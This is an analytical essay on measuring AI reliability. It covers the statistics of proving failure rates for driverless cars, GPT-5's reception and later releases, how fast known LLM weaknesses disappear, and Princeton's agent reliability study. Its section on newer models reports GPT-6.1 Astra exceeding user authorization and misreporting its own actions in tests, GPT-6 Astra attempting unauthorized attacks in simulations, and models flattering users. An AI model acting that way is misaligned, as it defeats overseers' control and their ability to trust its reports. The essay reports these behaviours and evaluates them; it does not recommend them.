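Most of the miles self-driving cars travel repeat earlier situations, so total mileage is a poor measure of how close the cars are to being reliable. A company can do better by searching its records for unusual events, or by staging them, than by waiting for them to occur naturally.

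### Proving a low failure rate

A developer who has removed enough of the rare errors still has to show that the system is reliable. If a system fails once in *N* uses, the chance that it gets through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3*N*, and it is even lower for a system that fails more often. So after about 3*N* uses without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in *N* uses.

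The last column applies this to the office that uses a language model 50 times a day.

| Failure rate to prove | Uses without a failure | Time at 50 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |

Someone also has to check each of those outputs, or a failure could go unnoticed. One failure during the test raises the required number of uses from 3*N* to about 4.7*N*, and two raise it to 6.3*N*.

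A system that only just meets the reliability target will probably fail the test. If it fails on average once in *N* uses, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3*N* uses without a failure. A system that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A developer who wants a good chance of proving 99.99% reliability with a test of this length therefore needs a system that is about 99.999% reliable.

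In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They based this on the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

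Real cars have accidents, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% lower than human drivers' rate.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
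| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

In the bottom row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. To reach that chance for deaths, the fleet of 100 cars would need to drive for about 500 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which don't depend on that distribution, and it makes little difference to the 11 billion, since a car 20% safer than people would still have about 99 deaths over that distance. It is stronger for a very safe car. For a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give only about 180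 million miles. But a record of that length couldn't settle the matter, because even one with no deaths has to reach 275 million.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to that, but at least one of its crashes was fatal. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Under a strict count, including that death, whoever was at fault, raises the requirement to at least 435 million miles.

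Researchers can measure common failures much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a comparison of Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for people. Outsiders can do such studies only if they know how far the cars have driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies don't have to report their mileage, so the institute had to rely on Waymo's figures.

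Both sides of the comparison also change during the test. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because people were driving safer vehicles. Developers keep updating their software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car safe by test-driving alone before selling it. They recommended simulations, staged scenarios and small pilot services, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in, but they still expected some uncertainty to remain.

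### Is the rule reliable?

The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is an engineer's observation. Karpathy was speaking from memory and couldn't say whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. *Humans are very reliable agents* and Gorman also rely on experience instead of measurements, and none of the three defines a unit of work. Tesla's fleet and computing power surely grew during Karpathy's five years, so if each nine took the same time, the later ones probably used more data and computing power.

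Hutter's model gives a reason why the rule might hold, but its learner only memorizes. It would treat a school bus on a wet street as a new situation even if it had seen a thousand on dry streets. Real systems generalize, so one example can help them with many new situations. The model also assumes that the learner needs to see each situation only once, which is too optimistic, since Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the first software update.

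The model may also poorly describe how language models learn from text. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyzes learners that must learn the rules of an artificial language, where some rules are much rarer than others. The error falls at the rate Hutter's formula predicts when the learner sorts examples into classes. But when it predicts the next piece of text, as in pre-training, the rare rules change the level at which the error settles, not how quickly it gets there. Collecting more text of the same kind would not remove all of this learner's remaining error.

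A better method can reduce the data needed by a constant factor, or it can change the slope. If frequencies fall as 1/*i*², a method that learns as much from one example as the old method did from ten gains half a nine once, and each further nine still takes 100 times the data. Changing the slope helps far more. If a method generalizes so well that each nine takes only ten times the data, three more nines take 1,000 times as much data instead of a million times. Zhao and Ren point out that a measured slope describes one family of models over the range researchers have tested, and that a new way of training can change it. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a system built differently would improve.

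Engineers can also reduce the number of rare situations a system faces by limiting where it works. A robotaxi that stays in one city encounters fewer kinds of junction and weather than one that goes everywhere. Zhao and Ren calculate that if the number of situations is finite, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, so the later nines of reliability become easier to reach. The same could be true of a language model that only sorts invoices from a fixed list of suppliers.

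A system can also survive a situation it has never seen by being careful. One reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* argued that people avoid disasters this way, as when a driver slows down for something strange ahead without knowing what it is. The same reader guessed that existing software could reach six or seven nines on the handwritten digits if it could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% (20 of 10,000 images). Another reader doubted this would be so easy on more complicated tasks, each of which might need a lot of engineering. The response also has to be careful enough. Slowing down did not protect the Waymo in San Antonio from the flood.

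## Did GPT-5 and its successors bring a leap or small steps?

GPT-5 was a small step up from the models OpenAI had released a few months earlier, but a large one from GPT-4, which was more than two years old by then. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, the best scores on two very hard tests rose from 5% or less to more than 95%, although many people had seen only the small step and concluded that language models had stalled. The improvement came through frequent releases, and some newer models behaved worse than the ones they were meant to replace.

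### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

These were OpenAI's main releases over the period. The company also released many smaller versions.

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A much larger training run than GPT-3.5's |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | One model for text, images and sound |
| December 2024 | o1 (preview in September) | Wrote out a chain of thought before answering |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | A still larger pre-training run, without the chain of thought |
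| April 2025 | o3 | More training in reasoning, and use of tools while reasoning |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | A fast model and a reasoning model, with software that chooses between them |
| By early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Could find and exploit new security flaws by itself |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Took the place of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had shelved |

OpenAI's competitors were improving just as quickly. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

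### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

Nearly two and a half years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and people who followed the field had tried several better models in the meantime. If five releases in a row each cut errors by 30%, the fifth would make 83% fewer errors than the model before the first, but someone who tried every release would see only a 30% improvement each time. Most people compared GPT-5 with o3 or GPT-4o, the models they had been using just before it came out.

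Developers had also changed how they improved their models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that models predict text better, by a regular amount, as developers add computing power, data and size. But the returns diminish. By the paper's fit, ten times the computing power lowers a model's prediction error by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. The computer scientist Cal Newport therefore gets the shape of this power law wrong when he compares it to a hockey stick in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker a week after GPT-5 came out. GPT-3 and GPT-4 felt like leaps partly because each used many times more computing power than the model before it.

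By 2024, increasing scale by another multiple had become very expensive and seemed to bring smaller gains. Newport recounts The Information's reporting on Orion, an OpenAI model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told staff it would be significantly better than GPT-4. Orion beat earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and OpenAI eventually released it as GPT-4.5. Elon Musk's company xAI pre-trained Grok 3 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the model didn't clearly outperform its competitors.

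Developers then put more effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning, which helps most in mathematics and programming. Newport mentions a popular YouTube reviewer who got a much better chess game from GPT-5 than from o4-mini-high, an earlier reasoning model. The same reviewer preferred GPT-4o's birthday invitation to GPT-5's, so someone who used ChatGPT mostly for that kind of writing had little reason to be impressed.

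GPT-5's design made it even harder to see what was new. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch report from the news outlet Puck, describes a "real-time router" that sends each prompt to either the fast model or the reasoning model. Two people could therefore ask "GPT-5" similar questions and get answers from different models. Because OpenAI disclosed so little about the reasoning model, the University of Edinburgh's *GPT 5 has AI just plateaued* raises the possibility that it may just query existing models repeatedly until they give better results.

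### The reception

Altman had set very high expectations. At the launch he compared talking to GPT-3 to talking to a high school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to a "PhD level expert" in any subject. Within hours people were posting its mistakes. Marcus pointed out in *GPT-5 hot take*, published on launch day, that at least two charts in OpenAI's presentation had bars that didn't match their numbers. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.

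Users also petitioned OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which it had removed from ChatGPT, and the company restored it. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a post on his website, that the petition drew more than 4,000 signatures within days. The petition is better evidence of what users liked than of what the models could do. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering than GPT-4o, and it warned at the launch that such changes can make users less satisfied.

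Two days after GPT-5 launched, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in a post titled *GPT-5*. He granted that it was not a terrible model and that it had answered several of his first questions correctly. But it still broke the rules of chess and misunderstood pictures, and it scored lower than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Marcus attributed these failures to language models' poor performance on problems that differ from the ones they trained on, a weakness he had been reporting in neural networks since 1998. Researchers at Arizona State University had recently reached a similar conclusion, calling the models' written reasoning "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training data.

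Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and wrote that tuning could make a Camry more useful but never turn it into a Ferrari. He wrote that if the sceptics he interviewed were right, AI would make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years. It would change programming and academic work a great deal, and most other jobs much less.

Marcus also wrote that he would have been impressed if users had gone a week without finding lots of ridiculous errors. Even a very good chatbot would almost certainly fail that test if it were popular. If it answered a billion prompts a day with 99.999% reliability, it would still give 10,000 bad answers a day, and people would share the funniest ones. Screenshots of those answers can show what kinds of mistakes a model still makes, but not how often it makes them.

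### How many fewer errors did GPT-5 make?

In the main comparison in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 and older models answered anonymized prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT, and could search the web. GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When GPT-5 reasoned first, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one.

The last column of the table converts each improvement into nines.

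| What OpenAI tested | Older model | GPT-5's result | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a factual error, typical prompts | GPT-4o | About 45% fewer | 0.3 |
| The same, with reasoning | o3 | About 80% fewer | 0.7 |
| False claims in long factual answers | o3 | About six times fewer | 0.8 |
| Confident answers about images that testers had removed | o3 | 9%, down from 86.7% | 1.0 |
| Deceptive answers in typical conversations | o3 | 2.1%, down from 4.8% | 0.4 |
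| Flattering replies to prompts designed to elicit them | GPT-4o | Under 6%, down from 14.5% | At least 0.4 |

These are substantial gains for one release. If o3 made factual errors in one answer out of 10, GPT-5 with reasoning would make them in one out of 50. A person who relied on the answers would notice the difference but would still need to check anything important. OpenAI's announcement gives only the relative improvement for the first three rows, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 was wrong.

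Letting the model think for longer helped somewhat more. On over 1,000 difficult work-related prompts, GPT-5 pro, which uses extra computing power on each question, made 22% fewer major errors than GPT-5 with ordinary reasoning, a gain of about a tenth of a nine in reliability.

GPT-5 scored almost the same as GPT-4o on an outside test. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports scores from the Hallucination Leaderboard, which measures how often a model adds unsupported statements when it summarizes a document. GPT-5 did so 1.4% of the time, compared with 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for GPT-4. This test is narrower than OpenAI's because the model is given the facts. GPT-4 already made few of these errors, so GPT-5 had less room to improve.

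The move to GPT-4 may not have reduced errors by more than this. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world. That would be an 80% cut in failures if GPT-3.5 had failed about 24% of the time, but a 38% cut if it had failed half the time. OpenAI used different tests for the two launches, so an exact comparison is impossible. Still, GPT-4 probably seemed like a leap more because of the new things it could do than because of an unusual drop in its error rate.

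### Test scores since GPT-5

ARC-AGI-2, where Marcus noted that GPT-5 was behind, is a test made up of colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, to keep models from relying on memory. In May 2025 François Chollet and colleagues, who designed the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to a statement from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

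Scores also rose on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of it at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, including the last problem no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to tell the best models apart.

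| Test | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 1 in 24 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% (revised version) | 1 in 42 |

Nobody who thought models had plateaued in August 2025 would have predicted these scores. On ARC-AGI-2, the failure rate fell by a factor of 23 in 18 months, a gain of about 1.4 nines. Some of that gain may come from practice, since a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles even if the model has never seen the test puzzles. Practice is a weaker explanation for the gains on FrontierMath, where each problem can take a specialist days to solve.

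Neither test can show whether a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Scores on both end between 90% and 99%, and Tier 4 had only about 50 problems when it launched, far too few to distinguish a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.99% of the time. Both tests also measure whether a model can solve very hard problems, whereas a company that wants to automate its invoices needs to know how often the model gets an easy invoice wrong.

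### Do known weaknesses disappear?

Researchers have documented hundreds of faults in language models, but the models have often changed by the time a journal publishes the work. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gives the example of an Oxford University study on health advice. When the study appeared in early 2026, critics could point out that its participants had used older models such as GPT-4o.

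In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford measured how quickly findings about language models go out of date. They took 50 widely cited findings and repeated each experiment on 20 newer models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by model release date, then compared the estimated size on 30 September 2026 with the size in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

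| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing the names of software packages, losing track of instructions in long conversations |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring their own writing, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

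The clearest success is the drop in invented citations. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations, though some others still do.

The findings that expired lasted about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarizes a report in Nature. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, but kept describing Black women as resilient for more than three years. The average understates how long weaknesses last because it leaves out the 28 that have not expired. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were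 still noticeable two years after publication. Turner (2026) exaggerates in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* when he writes that most of the claims stop being true within a few months.

An expired weakness can also be far from solved. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding on fake citations would have counted as expired even if its trend line had stopped at 11%. Cutting an effect by four fifths adds 0.7 of a nine, about the same as OpenAI's claimed improvement from o3 to GPT-5. Expiry is also judged by a trend across all 20 models, so an effect can expire while it remains strong in some of them.

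Famous weaknesses are also likely to disappear faster than obscure ones, because developers read the same papers as everyone else. When GPT-5 came out, users found that it miscounted the letters in "blueberry", and OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem by the time Marcus tried it, within two days of the launch. The study therefore provides good evidence that developers can remove a fault once people know about it, but much less evidence about the many rare faults that nobody has written a paper about.

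Fixing one fault can also expose another. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) compares two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, at writing tests that reproduce a reported software bug. The newer model failed much less often, and far fewer of its tests broke for mechanical reasons. But it wrote slightly more tests based on a misreading of the bug report. Some tests that would once have crashed now ran properly but checked the wrong thing. These errors are harder to spot than crashes because a programmer has to compare the test with the bug report to find them.

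People can also see more errors overall even when the newest models make fewer. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told Nature that made-up references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more researchers now use language models, including older ones.

### Newer models that behave worse

Updates don't improve everything, and some make a model worse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to write messages promoting things like joining a terrorist group. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models refused almost every time and did better than their predecessors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly everything and did worse than its predecessor.

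OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a model that could finish complicated tasks with less help from people, but on 28 September it announced that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorized and for telling the user what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. In some tests it misreported its own actions.

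NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. The two changes may well be related. A model that has learned to keep working past obstacles will finish more tasks, but sometimes the obstacle is a rule, or a point where it should have asked for permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI's choice as one between a more persistent model and a safer one.

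The model before it, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar tendency. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, Mint reports, but OpenAI still released it.

OpenAI's decision is reassuring because it shows that the company's tests can stop a bad release. It also means that a business using one model can't assume the next version will be at least as dependable. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks after the cancellation.

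### Which predictions of a plateau held up?

Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better than GPT-5 was wrong about ability, as became clear in little more than a year. He may have been right that ever-larger pre-training runs were producing smaller gains, but he wrongly assumed that post-training could only tune abilities the models already had. Developers don't publish enough about their recent models for outsiders to tell how much each stage contributed, but together the two stages produced far more than a tuned version of the earlier models.

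Marcus's claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems has also weakened. He used ARC-AGI-2 as evidence in August 2025, but the test no longer supports him. His argument that building bigger models would not be enough has held up better, since developers also added long chains of thought, reinforcement learning and tools. But he wanted them to combine language models with explicit, symbolic models of the world, and they achieved high scores on these tests without visibly doing that. Marcus could reply that a language model that writes and runs a program to solve a puzzle is already partly the hybrid he asked for.

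Marcus's predictions about errors have held up better. Shortly before the launch, he wrote in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* that the model would be much better than GPT-4 and would amaze people. He predicted that it would also make stupid mistakes that were hard to foresee, state falsehoods fluently, and fail to follow human values reliably. He had copied nearly all of the text from his Christmas Day 2022 essay about GPT-4, changing the 4 to a 5. All three predictions about its faults came true. Late in 2026 OpenAI had to shelve a model partly because it misreported its own work, so at least the prediction about human values could have been repeated for GPT-6.

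*From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a survey from April 2026, supports him on this. It lists false statements, sensitivity to prompt wording and general unreliability among the problems that recur in every generation. This is compatible with the Stanford results, because the survey covers broad kinds of failure and Queen and Zou tested particular ones. Models have almost stopped inventing academic citations, for example, but they still make other false statements.

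Marcus's predictions were easy to get right because they contained no numbers. He wrote that GPT-5 would make "a significant number" of stupid errors. That would be true of a model that made them in one answer out of 10 and, with enough users, of one that made them in one out of 10,000. Someone would need to check everything the first model wrote, but many offices could use the second without checking its answers.

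## Has reliability kept pace with ability?

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents' average success has risen much faster since 2024 than their ability to repeat a result, cope with a reworded request or tell when they are likely to fail. The lag is real, but the study's overall score exaggerates it in some ways, because a weak agent can score almost as well as a strong one. A newer Google test, made up of questions that most people find easy, gives more favorable results. The best model was right every time on more than 90% of question groups, and most of the models' errors involved pictures.

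### One success or success every time

When researchers let a model try the same task *k* times, they can report two very different numbers: pass@k, the chance that at least one try succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ.

The table compares a model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task with one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

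| Tries | 90% on every task: at least one success | 90% on every task: all succeed | Always solves nine in ten: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 43% | 90% |

With four tries, the first model scores almost 100% on pass@4 but poorly on pass^4, while the second scores 90% on both. A wide gap between the two measures means that the model can do the tasks but not consistently. If there is no gap, it fails at the same tasks every time.

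A programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep the one that works should care about pass@4. An airline's customers each get only one answer, so the airline should care about pass^4. Pass^4 is demanding because a model needs a 99.75% chance of success on each independent try to have a 99% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

Real models fall between the two in the table. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three fairly small models on school mathematics problems, varying details such as the numbers, and found that the failures were systematic rather than random. By concentrating on the versions where a model was likely to fail, they could measure its failure rate with up to 156 times fewer answers than by choosing versions at random. This makes rare failures easier to find, but a user whose work resembles one of the bad versions will see errors far more often than the model's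 average rate.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues published a first version of their study in February 2026, with 14 models and 18 months of releases. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 24 months of releases, up to the middle of 2026. They tested the models as agents on two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. People get more than 90% of them right.
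- τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Such errors can make a model look worse or better than it is. An agent that correctly solves a task whose answer key is wrong seems both mistaken and overconfident. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that wrong labels can also hide a model's remaining failures, because nobody can tell those failures apart from faults in the test.

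Each agent did every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it would not pick its next word at random. The results still varied, because a busy server groups requests differently from one moment to the next, which slightly changes the rounding in its calculations.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, simulated faults in 20% of tool calls, and changed details such as date formats and database field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the records to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

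They turned all this into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Part of reliability | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between two runs |
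| | Cost and time | e⁻ᵛ, where *v* is the average of the standard deviation divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| | Changed formats | The same ratio, with changed formats |
| | Reworded requests | The same ratio, with paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, for groups of tasks with similar confidence |
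| | Discrimination | The chance that a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that had one |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has its own score.

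### What the study found

Accuracy, which here means average success, rose steadily on both benchmarks. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents find it easier to be consistent on τ-bench's customer service tasks because they have only a few valid actions, whereas they can take many different paths to answer GAIA's questions on the open web.

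On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the agents' average accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their average reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA alone, accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test.

These ranges make the contrast look larger than it is, because even the least reliable agent scores 0.69. A fairer comparison is how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. On GAIA, the most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one. The shortfall in reliability is about half as large for the most reliable agent as for the least reliable. Reliability still varies less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

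Some parts of reliability have also improved more than others. Recent models break far fewer rules than older ones, although wrong charges and refunds remain their most common violation. Their average confidence is also closer to their average success rate. Consistency has improved little, and larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Models that reason before answering are generally more reliable than those that don't, but their accuracy has still improved faster than their reliability.

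Agents remain poor at predicting which tasks they will get wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tasks it will fail. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were even modestly useful for identifying failures. A firm can't rely on ratings like these to decide which cases to check.

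### What can an unreliable agent score?

On GAIA, an agent that answers only 25.7% of questions correctly has a reliability score of 0.82, fifth out of 15 and level with an agent that answers 76.2% correctly. The researchers tried to measure how an agent fails, which they call reliability, separately from how often it fails, which they call accuracy. Their score can therefore rate these two agents as equally reliable, though few people would.

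Outcome consistency shows what this choice leaves out. The least accurate agent on GAIA and the most accurate one both score 0.84, since failing every time is as consistent as succeeding every time. With five runs of each task, a score of 0.84 means that two runs of the same task end differently about 10% of the time. In half of those cases the first run succeeds and the next one fails. From this and the accuracy figures, we can work out how often each agent repeats a success:

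| On GAIA | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 12.9% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Succeeds twice in a row (pass^2) | About 8% | About 74% |
| Succeeds again after one success | About 61% | About 94% |

Someone who has seen an agent do a task once mostly wants to know whether it will do it again. By that standard, the most accurate agent is much more reliable than the least accurate one, although the two have the same score. Accuracy rose with release date, so the least accurate agent is probably one of the oldest, and this kind of reliability has probably improved a lot. But after a first success, the most accurate agent would still fail the same task about one time in 16, which makes its reliability little more than one nine (90%).

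When the best agent on GAIA fails a task, it also usually fails on a second try. Allowing two tries raises the share of tasks it solves at least once from about 79% to about 84%. If it had the same chance of success on every task, two tries would raise that share to about 96%.

Other features of the overall score slow its growth. Robustness makes up a third of it, and most agents already cope well with tool faults and changed formats, so they have little room to improve there. An agent can also look robust because it has few successes to lose. One that gets only 34.4% on GAIA has a perfect score on all three robustness measures. Safety has improved a lot, but it isn't counted in the overall score.

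The Brier score, by contrast, makes the lag look smaller than it is, because more accurate agents can score higher on predictability without getting any better at spotting their own failures. An agent that is always completely confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. One that states its true average success rate on every task gets 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

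### Does it matter how an agent reaches the answer?

Two of the consistency measures compare the actions an agent takes in different runs, even if every run succeeds. Agents choose a similar mix of actions each time but often perform them in a different order.

The order of an agent's steps sometimes matters. If a shopping agent charges the customer's card before checking the stock and is then interrupted, the customer may have paid for a product that is out of stock. Companies that audit their agents also want to know what those agents will do. But a researcher who needs one fact doesn't care which of two good websites it came from, and an agent that can find another route may cope better when a website is down. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and suggest that users leave out these measures if they value flexibility.

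If consistency counted only outcomes, ignoring the path and the cost, the agents' overall reliability would range from 0.70 to 0.88 instead of 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent, which ranks third, would tie with the top two. Penalties for taking a different path to the right answer therefore don't explain the small spread in reliability.

### Asking the same thing in different words

Reworded requests caused more trouble than broken tools. The new wording imitates how people type, with abbreviations, missing words and the occasional typo. For example, a formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower might become a hurried note ending in "latest census pls".

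On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy under such changes. On GAIA, the agent with the highest reliability score kept only 77% of its accuracy, which would take it from 68.5% to about 53%. An agent with slightly higher accuracy, 73.3%, kept 96% and would fall only to about 70%. A company choosing between them would learn more from this difference than from their overall reliability scores, which are 0.85 and 0.84.

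Rabanser and colleagues think GAIA is harder in this respect because a small misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. In customer service, even a clumsily worded request usually leads to one of a few possible actions.

Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information, but a rewrite can still make a question vaguer, and GAIA marks nearly right answers as wrong. The failures matter less in a conversation where the agent can ask what the user meant, but an unattended agent that receives customers' emails has to deal with whatever they write.

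### Do later models change the result?

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The researchers also corrected a mistake in their measure of outcome consistency that four readers had pointed out. In the first version, a task scored zero unless all five runs had the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Those agents now score 0.36 and 0.04. Partly because of this change, the range of outcome consistency rose from 30–75% in the first version to 55–87% on the current dashboard.

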